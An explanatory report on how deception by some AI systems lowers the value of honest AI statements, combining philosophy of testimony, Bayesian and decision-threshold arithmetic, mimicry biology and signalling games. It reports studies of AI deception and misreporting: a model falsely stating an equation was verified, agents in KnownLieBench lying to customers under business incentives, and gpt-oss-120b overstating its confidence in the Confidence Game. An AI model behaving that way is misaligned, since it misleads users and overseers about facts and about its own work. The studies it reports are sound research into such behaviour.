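# How deceptive AI statements affect the value of honest ones

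## What AI testimony is and how one false statement can count against others

AI testimony is a statement that an AI system invites a person to believe on the system's word, such as a chatbot's answer to a medical question or a coding agent's report that its tests passed. Some of these statements are deceptive. It is an open question whether deception by some systems, or on some occasions, makes all such statements less valuable to the people who hear them. Biologists have similarly asked since the nineteenth century whether harmless animals weaken the warning colours of dangerous ones by copying them.

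Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant whether the law gives a landlord a fixed number of days to return a deposit, and the assistant correctly answers yes. The day before, the tenant read an article on the news site Forkast about a different product, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks), that model had edited a research draft to say that an equation was computed and verified, when nobody had done either. Should the tenant now believe the answer about the deposit less, and if so, by how much?

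### Testimony, deception and error

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can testify. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, accepts that people form beliefs from what such systems tell them but denies that those beliefs are based on testimony. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 master's thesis, recommends treating AI as if it were a human testifier where that is appropriate. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) borrows a distinction from the philosophers Miranda Fricker and Edward Craig between informants, whose word we engage with, and mere sources of information, such as thermometers. It argues that people treat AI systems as informants about facts and reasoning but dismiss out of hand what the same systems say about their inner states. This report doesn't need to settle the dispute. Here, AI testimony means any statement that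 invites belief on the system's word, whether or not anyone could hold the system answerable for it.

A deceptive output is a false or misleading statement that a system produces because the system, or someone using it, gains if people believe it. An honest error is a false statement without that cause. If the tenant's assistant gives the wrong deadline because its training data were out of date, it has made an honest error. If a letting agency runs the assistant, and the assistant gives the same wrong deadline because the agency profits from holding deposits longer, the statement is deceptive, even if the wording is identical.

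This definition does not require the machine to want anything, and much of the research literature takes the same line. In 2024 Peter Park and colleagues defined AI deception as a regular pattern of causing false beliefs that serves some end other than truth. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) notes that their definition does not require an AI to have beliefs or goals. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also sets intention aside. Its test, which draws partly on work about animal signals, is whether a signal leads the receiver to a false belief and then to an action that benefits the system. Francis Ward and colleagues define deception more strictly. As *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets out their conditions, S deceives T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes the proposition and it is false, and S does not believe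 it is true. The last condition separates deception from misleading someone by accident. For algorithms, the paper takes "believes" to mean "operates as though it were true", which an outsider can test.

Other papers define deception much more broadly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adapts a scale first devised for animals. The lowest level is passive deception (camouflage and mimicry), which the animal cannot stop. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, count any false, inaccurate or misleading output from ChatGPT as "banal" deception. The most common kinds their 220 survey respondents had encountered were over-simplification and outdated information. Most of these would be honest errors under the narrower definition, but the users still became more cautious.

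That reaction is understandable, because deception and error differ in how a statement came about, and the receiver sees only the statement. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new difficulty for those strategies. In experiments, people often fail to tell whether an adviser is malicious or mistaken.

### Belief that a speaker earns, and belief by default

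Two eighteenth-century Scots gave the classic answers to why anyone should take another's word. David Hume, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), held that we trust witnesses only because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts, and that our belief should be in proportion to that experience. A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other leave us doubtful, while a hundred with a single exception justify a good deal of assurance. On Hume's view, the cause of a falsehood matters rather little, since a delirious man and a notorious liar alike have "no manner of authority with us". Thomas Reid, writing in 1764, thought Hume had human nature backwards. In the chapter reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he describes two matching instincts, one to speak the truth and one to believe what we are told. He says that children believe everything until they meet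 with deceit. He also argues that the authority of testimony is "only weakened" by lies, "but not destroyed", because even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for each lie.

Reid's default rests on a human instinct. A language model's tendencies come from training, so extending the default to machines requires a further argument. Hume's account carries over more easily, but it doesn't specify whose record the tenant should check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* divides Hume's successors on this point into global reductionists, who ask for reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable, and local reductionists, who ask for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Critics of the global view object that testimony is not a single kind of thing, since the same friends may be very reliable about their own taste in music and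 unreliable about politics.

A person who keeps one mental record for "AI" is in the global reductionist's position. This person is pooling, which means treating several senders as one class because the receiver cannot or does not tell them apart. A sender makes a statement or gives a signal, and a receiver must decide what to do about it. Pooling can be lazy, but it can also be the best option for someone in the tenant's place, since a website's help window may not name the model behind it and few people have checked enough answers from any one model to know its record.

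### Worth, reliance and stated trust

If the tenant does become warier, that could mean several things. The evidential value of a statement is how much it should change the beliefs of someone who knows how often such statements are true. Reliance is how people act on a statement, such as whether the tenant cites the deadline in a letter to the landlord. Stated trust is how much people say they trust a source when asked. These can change independently. Someone can tell a pollster that chatbots are untrustworthy and follow a chatbot's advice the same evening, and users can come to rely less on an honest system even though its answers are as good as before. Researchers call reliance well calibrated when people rely on a source about as much as its record warrants.

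Only evidential value follows from arithmetic, and a small example shows when a falsehood by one sender should count against another.

Let the tenant believe that assistants come in two kinds. Candid ones answer 2% of yes-or-no questions falsely and slanted ones 30%, whichever way the truth lies, and one assistant in five is slanted. The falsehood rate, written *q*, is the share of a sender's statements that are false, through deception or error. For an assistant of unknown kind the tenant should expect

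*q* = 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.076.

Now the tenant picks one of assistant A's answers at random, checks it, and finds it false. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is slanted rises from 0.20 to 0.06 / 0.076, or about 0.79, and A's expected *q* rises to 0.241.

Assistant B, which the tenant has not checked, is the one that answered the question about the deposit. Let *s* be the probability that A and B must be of the same kind because they share whatever settles it, perhaps a developer or a training method. Otherwise their kinds are independent, and A's falsehood carries no news about B. So

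*q* for B = (1 − *s*) × 0.076 + *s* × 0.241.

The table gives the results when B answers "yes", both for a question on which the tenant had no prior leaning and for one where "yes" had seemed only 10% likely.

| Probability *s* that A and B share a kind | Expected *q* for B | Belief in B's "yes", from 50% | Belief in B's "yes", from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6% | 92% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 84% | 37% |
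| 1 | 24.1% | 76% | 26% |

In the top row, A's falsehood does not reduce B's credibility. In the bottom row, where the tenant pools the two completely, B's "yes" goes from favouring the truth of the claim by about 12 to 1 to favouring it by about 3 to 1, even though B did nothing to cause the drop. This affects surprising claims most. Hume made a similar point about testimony to marvels, where the unlikelihood of the fact offsets much of a witness's credibility.

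Pooling also lets true answers raise trust in other statements, but slowly. After A's one falsehood, the tenant has to check about eight answers in a row from A, and find them all true, before the estimate returns to its starting value. If *q* reaches a level called the stopping threshold, which depends on what is at stake, a receiver does better to ignore the statements.

The example assumes that the tenant drew A's answer at random, but people don't come across news stories that way. Journalists and auditors look for lies, and a system that answers millions of questions will give them one whether it lies 2% or 30% of the time. News of a single lie therefore does little to show whether a system is the candid kind or the slanted kind, and by itself it should barely change the tenant's view of the system. Knowing how often the system lies would help more.

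### How often AI systems deceive

Measured rates of deception vary greatly with what researchers count and where they look. In a text from the period of GPT-5 that Longterm Wiki reproduces, OpenAI described the most common failures in deployment as simple deceptions, such as pretending to have finished a task. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI's own traffic between August 2025 and March 2026. Another model graded the final replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving the user about tool use. For one behaviour, "calculator hacking", they report a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.4, or roughly one reply in 2,800. They class it as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in training without doing what the score was supposed to measure,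 so it is related to deception but may not always be a case of it. Before they looked at the measured figures, they had forecast 1.7 per 100,000, which suggests that such forecasts can be far off even when the company making them holds the data.

In most ordinary use of AI, no one gains from a false answer. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) studies cases where someone does. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, casts a model as a customer-service agent in eight domains, including refunds, health-insurance claims and security deposits. In 64 of its 112 cases, a written rule entitles the customer to something the company would rather not give.

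Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question about whether the customer is entitled, given the policy and the record. The conversation counts only if the model answers correctly. This rules out the most common excuse for a false denial, that the model could not work out the right answer. The model then receives a private business objective that favours the company's preferred outcome and never mentions lying. A second model plays the customer, and a third reads the transcript and must quote the false claim before the researchers record a lie.

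Across eighteen models, the agent lied in 24–25% of these conversations on average. With no conflicting incentive, the rate was at most 2.1% for every model with a reported figure, and with an explicit instruction to deceive, it averaged around 69%. These are shares of conversations that contain a lie, so they are higher than the share of statements that were false would be. The check on what the agent knew covers the customer's entitlement but not any fees and deadlines the agent may have invented. When the researchers counted only lies from conversations in which the agent never disclosed what the customer was owed, the rate for the fifteen models with surviving transcripts fell from 21.9% to 14.7%. In a validation sample, human reviewers rejected about 9% of the lies that the judging model had flagged. Neither adjustment brings the lying rate close to the rate with no conflicting incentive.

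Lying rates varied widely around the average. GPT-5.5 never lied under incentive alone, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 52–54% of conversations. Six of the eighteen models stayed below 5% whatever the customer's initial trust, and eleven stayed above 20%. This split is closer to the two kinds of assistant in the worked example than one might expect of real systems. A customer who expects the average rate from every model will therefore doubt GPT-5.5 for no reason and trust DeepSeek-V4-Pro far too much.

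The study also varied how much the simulated customer trusted the agent at the start, which hardly changed how often agents lied. With the eleven models that lied most, though, customers who began with low trust caught 72% of the lies told under incentive alone, compared with 32% for those who began with high trust. The researchers had designed the customer to check less when it trusted more, so a difference in this direction was expected, and it doesn't show how people behave.

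For the tenant, the sharpest contrast is between the control and the incentive conditions. The same models, with the same knowledge, were nearly always truthful until somebody stood to gain. Hume listed a witness's interest in what they affirm among the grounds for suspicion, and Reid thought that even the worst men lie only under some temptation. On this evidence, the tenant has reason to discount the answers of a general-purpose assistant with no stake in the deposit slightly, and those of an assistant on the letting agency's website much more, even if both run on the same model.

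## How much falsehood a signal can carry before it is ignored

A tenant who believes an answer a little less may still act on it. Whether they do depends on how much they would gain from a true answer and lose from a false one.

### The stopping threshold

Suppose that following a true statement gains the receiver *b*, following a false one costs *c*, and ignoring a statement gives 0. If a share *q* of the statements are false, a receiver who follows all of them gets, on average,

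*V* = (1 − *q*)*b* − *qc*

per statement. This is positive as long as *q* is below *b*/(*b* + *c*), which is the stopping threshold.

Suppose the right deadline gets the tenant's deposit back sooner, a gain of 1, while a wrong one leads the tenant to file a claim too early and lose the fee, a loss of 4. The threshold is then 20%. Each extra percentage point of falsehood lowers the expected value of a statement by 0.05, of which 0.01 is the lost benefit of a true statement and 0.04 is the harm from the false one that replaces it. At 21%, almost four in five statements are true, but they are worthless to the tenant, who can't tell them from the false ones and does better to ignore them all.

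The tenant has caught assistant A in a falsehood. At these stakes, each of assistant B's answers is worth 0.62 if B has nothing in common with A. The value drops to 0.21 if there is an even chance that the two must be of the same kind, and if the tenant is sure that they must be, B's answers are no longer worth following. If a "yes" had seemed only 10% likely before B answered, B's "yes" is too doubtful to act on even without the bad news about A.

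This decline is hard to see in a receiver's behaviour. The statements lose value steadily as falsehood increases, but a receiver who applies the rule keeps following all of them until the threshold, and then follows none.

Doctors face the same choice when a diagnosis is uncertain. Under Pauker and Kassirer's approach, a doctor should treat once the probability of disease exceeds *H*/(*H* + *B*), where *H* is the harm of treating someone without the disease and *B* is the benefit of treating someone with it. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to estimate this threshold for tuberculosis. One South African study gave participants invented cases of patients with HIV and inferred the threshold from their decisions. The threshold was 3.4% for an unstable hospital patient with possible tuberculosis of the lungs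 and 79.6% for a stable one. At these thresholds, a diagnosis that is wrong 96 times in 100 still justifies treating the unstable patient, but one that is wrong 21 times in 100 does not justify treating the stable patient.

Receivers' actual reliance on signals can differ a great deal from what is optimal under the formula. For tuberculosis that a sputum smear has missed, calculations put the threshold for treatment at around a 2–3% probability of disease, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. de Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors may give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by doing nothing. If people feel similarly about acting on false AI statements, they will start ignoring AI statements at a rate of falsehood well below the calculated threshold.

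Developers can apply the same threshold to a model's answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*), and "I don't know" earns 0. A penalty of 4 corresponds to *t* = 80%, which matches the tenant's 20% threshold. Most popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better on them by guessing. Ideally the penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, but the paper calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. For the same reason, no single falsehood rate suits everybody. A system that is wrong 15% of the time is useful to the tenant but useless to someone for whom a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good.

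### Paying to check

The tenant could also look up the law. Suppose each look-up always reveals the truth but lowers the tenant's payoff by *k* = 0.2. A tenant who checks every statement and acts only on the true ones gets an average payoff of (1 − *q*)*b* − *k*. Checking is better than blindly following the statements when the expected harm *qc* exceeds *k*, which happens when *q* is above *k*/*c*, or 5%. It is better than ignoring them when the expected benefit (1 − *q*)*b* exceeds *k*, which happens when *q* is below 1 − *k*/*b*, or 80%.

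| Falsehood rate *q* | Value if followed | Value if checked | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.79 | Follow |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.75 | Follow or check |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.70 | Check |
| 20% | 0 | 0.60 | Check |
| 50% | −1.50 | 0.30 | Check |
| 80% | −3.00 | 0 | Check or ignore |
| 90% | −3.50 | −0.10 | Ignore |

Between 5% and 80%, the receiver loses only 0.01 for each extra point of falsehood, instead of 0.05, but has to check true statements too. At 6%, the tenant pays for 94 look-ups that confirm the answer to catch the six falsehoods in every 100 statements. Honest statements therefore lose part of their value, even though the tenant still acts on all of them.

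Birds may taste prey before eating it when the prey's colours have become an unreliable guide to whether it is good to eat, according to *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*.

The effort needed to check an answer depends partly on how a system presents it. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), cited sources make an answer easier to verify, while explanations may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. If a good link cut the tenant's effort from 0.2 to 0.02, checking would be worthwhile when anywhere from 0.5% to 98% of answers were false.

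### Pooling a reliable system with an unreliable one

Now let 70% of the statements a receiver hears come from a system that is false 1% of the time, and 30% from one that is false 70% of the time. A receiver who cannot tell them apart faces

*q* = 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.217.

With the tenant's stakes and no way to check, this receiver should ignore every statement, even those from a system that is right 99 times in 100. If each statement carried its sender's name, the receiver would follow the reliable system, gaining 0.95 from each of its statements, and ignore the other system. Telling the systems apart is worth an average of 0.665 per statement across both systems.

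If the unreliable system had produced 27% of the statements instead of 30%, the pooled rate would have been 19.6%. The receiver would have kept following every statement, gaining about 0.02 per statement. An observer who measured only reliance would have seen no problem, even though the statements had lost nearly all their value.

Checking statements prevents most of this loss. If each check reduces the payoff by 0.2, a receiver who pools the systems and checks everything gets 0.583 per statement. A receiver who can tell the systems apart follows the reliable one, checks the unreliable one, and gets 0.695. Pooling therefore does the most harm when people can neither identify the sender nor verify the claim.

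AI systems differ enough for this to matter. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 difficult factual questions. The models have no tools and are told to abstain when unsure. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and an abstention scores 0, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In the original results, GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and, judging by its published hallucination rate, about 49% incorrectly.

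Newer models do much better. Figures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, imply that, leaving out partly correct answers, Claude Fable 5.1 got about 24% of its answers wrong and Gemini 4 Carbon about 7%. Fable 5.1 still got more questions right, because it attempted more. At the tenant's stakes, Gemini's answers would be worth 0.64 each and Fable's would not be worth following. Someone who received equal numbers of answers from both models and pooled them would see a falsehood rate of about 16%, follow them all and gain 0.21 per answer. Following only Gemini's would gain 0.32, averaged over all the answers from both models.

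These are honest errors on questions that the test's designers chose for their difficulty, so they are weak evidence of error rates in everyday use. The threshold still applies to them, because a wrong deadline costs the tenant the same fee whatever caused the error.

### Warnings that survive heavy copying

Biologists have studied the same decision with the stakes reversed. Suppose a predator gains 1 by eating a harmless animal and loses 9 by attacking a harmful one. Both kinds have the same yellow and black bands, and a share *m* of the banded animals are harmless mimics. Attacking a banded animal brings *m* − 9(1 − *m*) on average, which is positive only if *m* exceeds 90%.

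A mimic's bands are a false warning, so *m* is the warning's falsehood rate. Heeding a true warning saves the predator 9, and heeding a false one forgoes a meal worth 1. The earlier formula gives a stopping threshold of 9/(9 + 1), again 90%. Until mimics make up 90% of banded animals, a predator that follows the rule leaves all of them alone, so the defended species suffers no extra attacks from being copied.

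Most mimics are imperfect copies, though, and a predator can use the differences. Kikuchi and Pfennig (2013), in *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection*, review models that treat this as a problem in signal detection theory, the study of decisions based on ambiguous evidence. The early ones include Smyth, Pearce and Oaten (1975), in *Batesian mimicry and signal detection theory*, and a 1985 model by Getty. In such models, the defended species and its mimics each vary in appearance, and their ranges overlap. With the stakes above, the predator should leave alone an animal of appearance *x* if

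P(*x* | harmful) / P(*x* | harmless) > (*m* / (1 − *m*)) × (1/9).

If half the banded animals are mimics, the right-hand side is 1/9, so the predator should avoid even an animal whose looks are eight times as common among mimics as among harmful animals. At *m* = 90% the right-hand side is 1, and the predator should attack any animal whose looks are even slightly more common among mimics. If the mimicry is perfect, the left-hand side is 1 and the condition reduces to the simple rule.

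This explains why inaccurate mimics can survive. Where the defended species is very harmful or very common, it is too risky for predators to act on small differences, so natural selection puts little pressure on mimics to improve. Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested this by asking people to tell artificial defended "prey" from mimics. Participants who mistook defended prey for a mimic received either a mild electric shock or only a vibration, depending on their group. The results fitted the prediction that worse consequences for mistakes protect less accurate mimics.

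The same reasoning can justify following some statements from a pool that is too unreliable to follow as a whole. Where 24% of answers are false and a mistake loses the receiver 4, the receiver can still follow answers with a feature, perhaps a precise citation, that is at least 1.3 times as common among true answers as among false ones. The cause of a falsehood does matter here, because honest errors may happen to lack the feature, while someone who benefits from a lie has a strong incentive to copy it.

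### Which AI statements resemble warnings

Suppose an app identifies mushrooms for a user who gains 1 from eating an edible mushroom and loses 9 from eating a poisonous one. If the app says "poisonous", avoiding the mushroom prevents a loss of 9 when the verdict is true and gives up a gain of 1 when it is false, so the user should follow these verdicts until 90% of them are false. If the app says "edible", eating the mushroom gains 1 when the verdict is true and loses 9 when it is false, so the user should stop following these verdicts when 10% of them are false. If 30% of each kind of verdict were false, the user should still avoid every mushroom the app calls poisonous, but should not eat any mushroom just because the app calls it edible.

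Many of the statements people want from AI systems are closer to "edible". A coding agent's report that its tests passed saves the user some work if true, but may let a serious fault through if false. The same is true of a legal deadline, a drug dose, or an assurance that a contract contains nothing unusual. Fraud alerts and suggestions to have a doctor look at a mole are closer to "poisonous", since a false alarm usually leads only to a phone call or an appointment. If deception became more common across all AI statements, people with a good sense of the stakes would stop acting on reassurances long before they stopped heeding warnings.

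The wording of a statement is not enough to show which kind it is. Advice to stop taking a prescribed medicine sounds like a warning, but following it can do great harm if it is false. A report of a security flaw may take a software maintainer hours to investigate. When false alarms cause serious harm or waste a lot of time, warnings also have a low threshold for being ignored.

A high threshold also has a drawback for receivers. At *m* = 80%, the predator is right to pass up eight safe meals for every two dangerous animals it avoids. Someone who sends fake alerts about a bank account can exploit this, because customers may sensibly keep responding to such alerts even when most are fake. The genuine alerts remain effective, but customers lose out when they respond to the fake ones.

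### Relaxing the assumptions

Receivers in the model know *q*, but real ones have to learn it, which takes a long time when *q* is near the threshold. If the threshold is 20% and a system's answers are false 15% of the time, a person needs to check about 200 randomly chosen answers before the margin of error (two standard errors) shrinks to the five-point difference.

In *On the strategic learning of signal associations* (Sherratt and Voll, 2022), 135 volunteers each saw 100 coloured symbols one at a time. Accepting a symbol won or lost a point, while rejecting it scored nothing and revealed nothing. The volunteers handled clearly good and clearly bad types of symbol much as theory predicts, but the models that best described their choices predict the right response to borderline types only after extensive learning. Because rejection reveals nothing, a person who wrongly ignores a source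 may never find out that it is reliable or has improved, whereas one who wrongly trusts it will run into its falsehoods.

Receivers can also learn from others' bad experiences. *The signal detection problem of aposematic prey revisited* (Hämäläinen and Thorogood, 2020) combined three experiments in which 79 great tits searched for pieces of almond in paper packets, with squares marking the bitter ones. Birds that had first watched a video of another bird reacting with disgust to a square attacked fewer of the marked packets. A bird's own tasting improved its choices only after it had eaten about eight bitter pieces, and stopped helping after about twenty. The video did not change how much the birds learned from tasting.

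The model also assumes that every false statement does the same harm. *The threshold model revisited* considers a medical version in which probabilities and stakes depend on each other. Deception gives a strong reason to expect such dependence, because people lie where they gain by it, which is often where the receiver has most to lose. Suppose following a true statement gains 1, and only 10% of statements are false, but these are the ones where a mistake loses 10. Following every statement then yields an average of 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, even though the falsehood rate is half the tenant's threshold.

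Some users say they check answers more when the stakes are higher. Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they verified answers when correctness was important, for instance in a university essay. One participant also mentioned checking more when an answer seemed illogical or was outside their own knowledge.

Real checks are imperfect. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a second AI model re-examined claims that an automated pipeline had already sorted into supported and false. It confirmed 82.4% of the false claims that human auditors had verified as false (234 of 284), and it disputed 3.7% of 300 supported ones. If the tenant's check performed like this and still cost 0.2, its value would be

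0.963(1 − *q*) − 4 × 0.176*q* − 0.2.

Checking would then be worthwhile at falsehood rates between about 7% and 46%, a much narrower range than 5% to 80%. The study's 906 second opinions cost $6.34 in total, less than a cent each, but even a free check of this quality would stop being worthwhile at about 58%. The checker is also an AI, so a receiver who distrusts all AI systems equally would have to discount its verdict too.

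People do not always check the answers that are wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw no information about the AI's uncertainty did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. When the display showed how uncertain each answer was as a whole, participants reported searching the internet for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. This was an improvement, but about half of the wrong answers still went unsearched.

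Ignoring a statement rarely has a value of exactly 0, because the receiver may have another source. If that source is worth *a*, the threshold falls to (*b* − *a*)/(*b* + *c*). With *a* = 0.5, the tenant should drop the assistant at 10% falsehood instead of 20%. Dill (1975) simulated the same idea in *Calculated risk-taking by predators as a factor in Batesian mimicry*, where predators take fewer risks on doubtful prey when they have more of other kinds to eat. Kokko, Mappes and Lindström argue in *Alternative prey can change model–mimic dynamics between parasitism and mutualism* that the supply of other prey can determine whether two species that look alike harm or help each other. So an AI system can become worth ignoring when a better one appears, even if its own record has not changed.

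By contrast, a receiver without alternatives may have reason to accept more falsehood when falsehood is more common everywhere. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, point out that the standard theory treats each decision as if it were the only one. In their model, an animal uses energy at every step, gains it only by foraging, and dies if it starves or forages while a predator is present. The standard theory implies that the animal should flee more readily when predators are common. In the model, the reverse is true, because the danger will still be there later and an animal that keeps fleeing will starve. This reversal occurs only if the danger persists and avoiding it leaves the animal worse off later. Someone who depends on AI answers to keep up at work, and has no time to look elsewhere, may be in a similar situation.

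Finally, the model holds *q* fixed, but senders can react to what receivers do. Kikuchi and Pfennig discuss whether a defended species could evolve away from its mimics to escape the harm of being copied. They think this will often fail, because the first animals with a new appearance carry a warning no predator recognises. An honest AI developer that introduced a new mark of reliability would have the same difficulty at first. But a developer can change its behaviour far faster than a species can, and one with a reputation to protect has a reason to do so.

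## Senders who protect a reputation, their own or their group's

The strength of that reason depends on what a developer gains from a false statement and what it loses when people stop believing its next one. Assuming a fixed rate of false statements leaves out this gain and loss. Economists have studied them with models in which the sender chooses what to say and the receiver, knowing this, decides how much to believe.

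### Cheap talk

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that the sender loses nothing by making and the receiver cannot check. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel studied how much such talk can convey when the sender and receiver want different things.

Suppose an AI agent knows how many hours of computing a job needs, and any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The customer wants to buy exactly that many hours, while the agent's provider wants to sell ten more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the hours bought and the hours it wants. If the customer believed exact figures, the agent would add ten to every figure, so the customer could not keep believing them.

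The agent can still convey whether a job is small (under 30 hours) or large. A customer who hears "small" buys 15 hours, the average for small jobs, and one who hears "large" buys 65. For a job of exactly 30 hours, the provider would like to sell 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so the agent gains nothing by switching labels. If the provider wanted to sell only five extra hours, the agent could distinguish three sizes of job. If the provider wanted to sell 25 or more extra hours, the agent could convey nothing, and the customer would ignore the agent and buy 50.

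Crawford and Sobel showed that, under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium in effect reports only which interval contains the truth. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.) Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better in the most informative equilibrium when the two sides' interests are closer.

The agent says nothing false in this example, since "large" means more than 30 hours and the job does need more than that. The customer still learns less than the agent knows, because a conflict of interest has made precise statements unbelievable. AI testimony can therefore lose evidential value even when none of it is false.

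### Honesty as an investment

In that model the two sides meet once. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers repeated dealings with someone whose motives are uncertain. A sender becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, so even a sender with bad motives has a reason to be honest for a while. The theory also describes when such a sender gains more by using that reputation to deceive.

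Suppose a sender gains 1 unit of benefit each month that people believe it, and values each month's benefit at 90% of the previous month's. Its credibility is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 units. If a single lie would permanently end people's belief, the sender tells the truth until it can gain more than 10 units by lying. Until then, its record is identical to that of a sender who would never lie.

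A good record on small matters is therefore weak evidence of honesty on large ones. A tenant who has checked fifty of an assistant's answers about bin collections has learned something about its honest mistakes, but little about what it would say if its operator stood to gain thousands by misleading them. To follow Hume's rule of proportioning belief to experience, the tenant would need experience of cases with similar temptations.

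Sobel's incentive also works only if a lie, once exposed, looks like a lie. Often it looks like a mistake.

### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this problem for AI agents that report their confidence before a user decides whether to give them a task. The user can do the task herself, which takes effort *e* and always succeeds, or pay the agent a fee *c* < *e* and risk failure. Success is worth *r*. The agent earns the fee even if it fails.

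Some agents are honest and always report their true chance of success. The rest are strategic and report whatever brings in the most fees. Agents also differ in ability, meaning the share of tasks that are easy for them. The user knows how common each type is but not which type she has. The game has two rounds, and each goes as follows:

1. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it.
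2. It reports high or low confidence.
3. The user delegates the task or does it herself.
4. If she delegates, she sees whether the agent succeeds, and she revises her beliefs about its honesty and ability. If she does the task herself, she has only the report to go on.

Delegating a task with a chance *p* of success brings the user *rp* − *c* on average, and doing it herself brings *r* − *e*. She should therefore delegate if *p* is above

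1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*.

With the values in the paper's experiment (*r* = 1, *e* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1), this cut-off is 0.6, which corresponds to a stopping threshold of 40% for high-confidence reports.

Now suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and half of all tasks are easy. In the last round a strategic agent has no future fees to protect. If users delegate after high reports, it reports high confidence every time. Where a share *h* of agents are honest, the chance of success after a high report is

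0.2 + 0.7/(2 − *h*).

| Share of agents that are honest | Success rate after a high report | User's best response to a high report | Average gain per task over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | Delegate | 0.15 |
| 75% | 76% | Delegate | 0.10 |
| 50% | 67% | Delegate | 0.05 |
| 25% | 60% | Either | 0 |
| 10% | 57% | Refuse | 0 |

If fewer than a quarter of agents are honest, users reject every high-confidence report, including those from honest agents, which are still right 90% of the time.

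The paper calls the situation below this line "distrust" and the one above it "conditional trust", in which the user delegates only after a high report. Conditional trust includes a region of "blind trust", where the agent's reputation for ability is so strong that the user may delegate regardless of what it reports.

### Why honest reporting unravels

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium in either round, even though an agent caught bluffing in the first could lose its second fee. Suppose every strategic agent told the truth in the first round and users expected this. Every report of high confidence would then come from an easy task, and users would attribute any failure to the one-in-ten chance that an easy task goes wrong. An agent with a hard task could report high confidence, collect the fee and lose nothing when it failed, because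 the failure would look like an honest mistake. Strategic agents would therefore start to bluff, and users would stop expecting honesty.

How much strategic agents bluff depends on how a failure would affect their reputation. In the earlier example, if users already know that half of tasks are easy, only the agent's honesty is in doubt. If strategic agents bluff on every hard task, 45% of all their tasks end in a failure after a high report, compared with 5% for honest agents. Each such failure therefore divides the odds that the agent is honest by nine.

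If more than 75% of agents are honest, the user still puts the chance that an agent is honest above 25% after it fails. Strategic agents then bluff every time, because their reputation will survive. If between about 29% and 75% are honest, one failure ends the user's trust. A strategic agent then bluffs on only some hard tasks if it values the second fee at more than 1.25 times the first. It may well do so, since the second round can stand for all later business. Such an agent bluffs more often in this range as users' general trust in agents rises, from 25% of hard tasks when half of agents are honest to 44% when 60% are.

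Between 25% and 29%, even a success can end the user's trust. Strategic agents send more high reports than honest ones, so a high report is slight evidence that the agent is strategic.

Agents can also understate their confidence. An agent that reports low confidence usually loses the fee, but the user never sees it fail. Strategic agents sometimes report low confidence on easy tasks for reasons like this, though in equilibrium they do so only where users believe that honest agents are a minority.

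### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. They told the model its true chance of success on each task, either 85% or 15%, so a misleading report could not be an honest mistake. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and weights on the first round, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, compared with 98% of those it had been told it would probably complete.

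Where theory predicts bluffing on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72%, partly because it underestimated how likely users were to accept a high report. Its estimates averaged 68% in cases where users were certain to accept.

The researchers calculated that this behaviour would cause a user who takes reports at face value to lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to agents that were all honest. Even a user who knows exactly how strategic agents report and how common they are could not avoid 71% of that loss.

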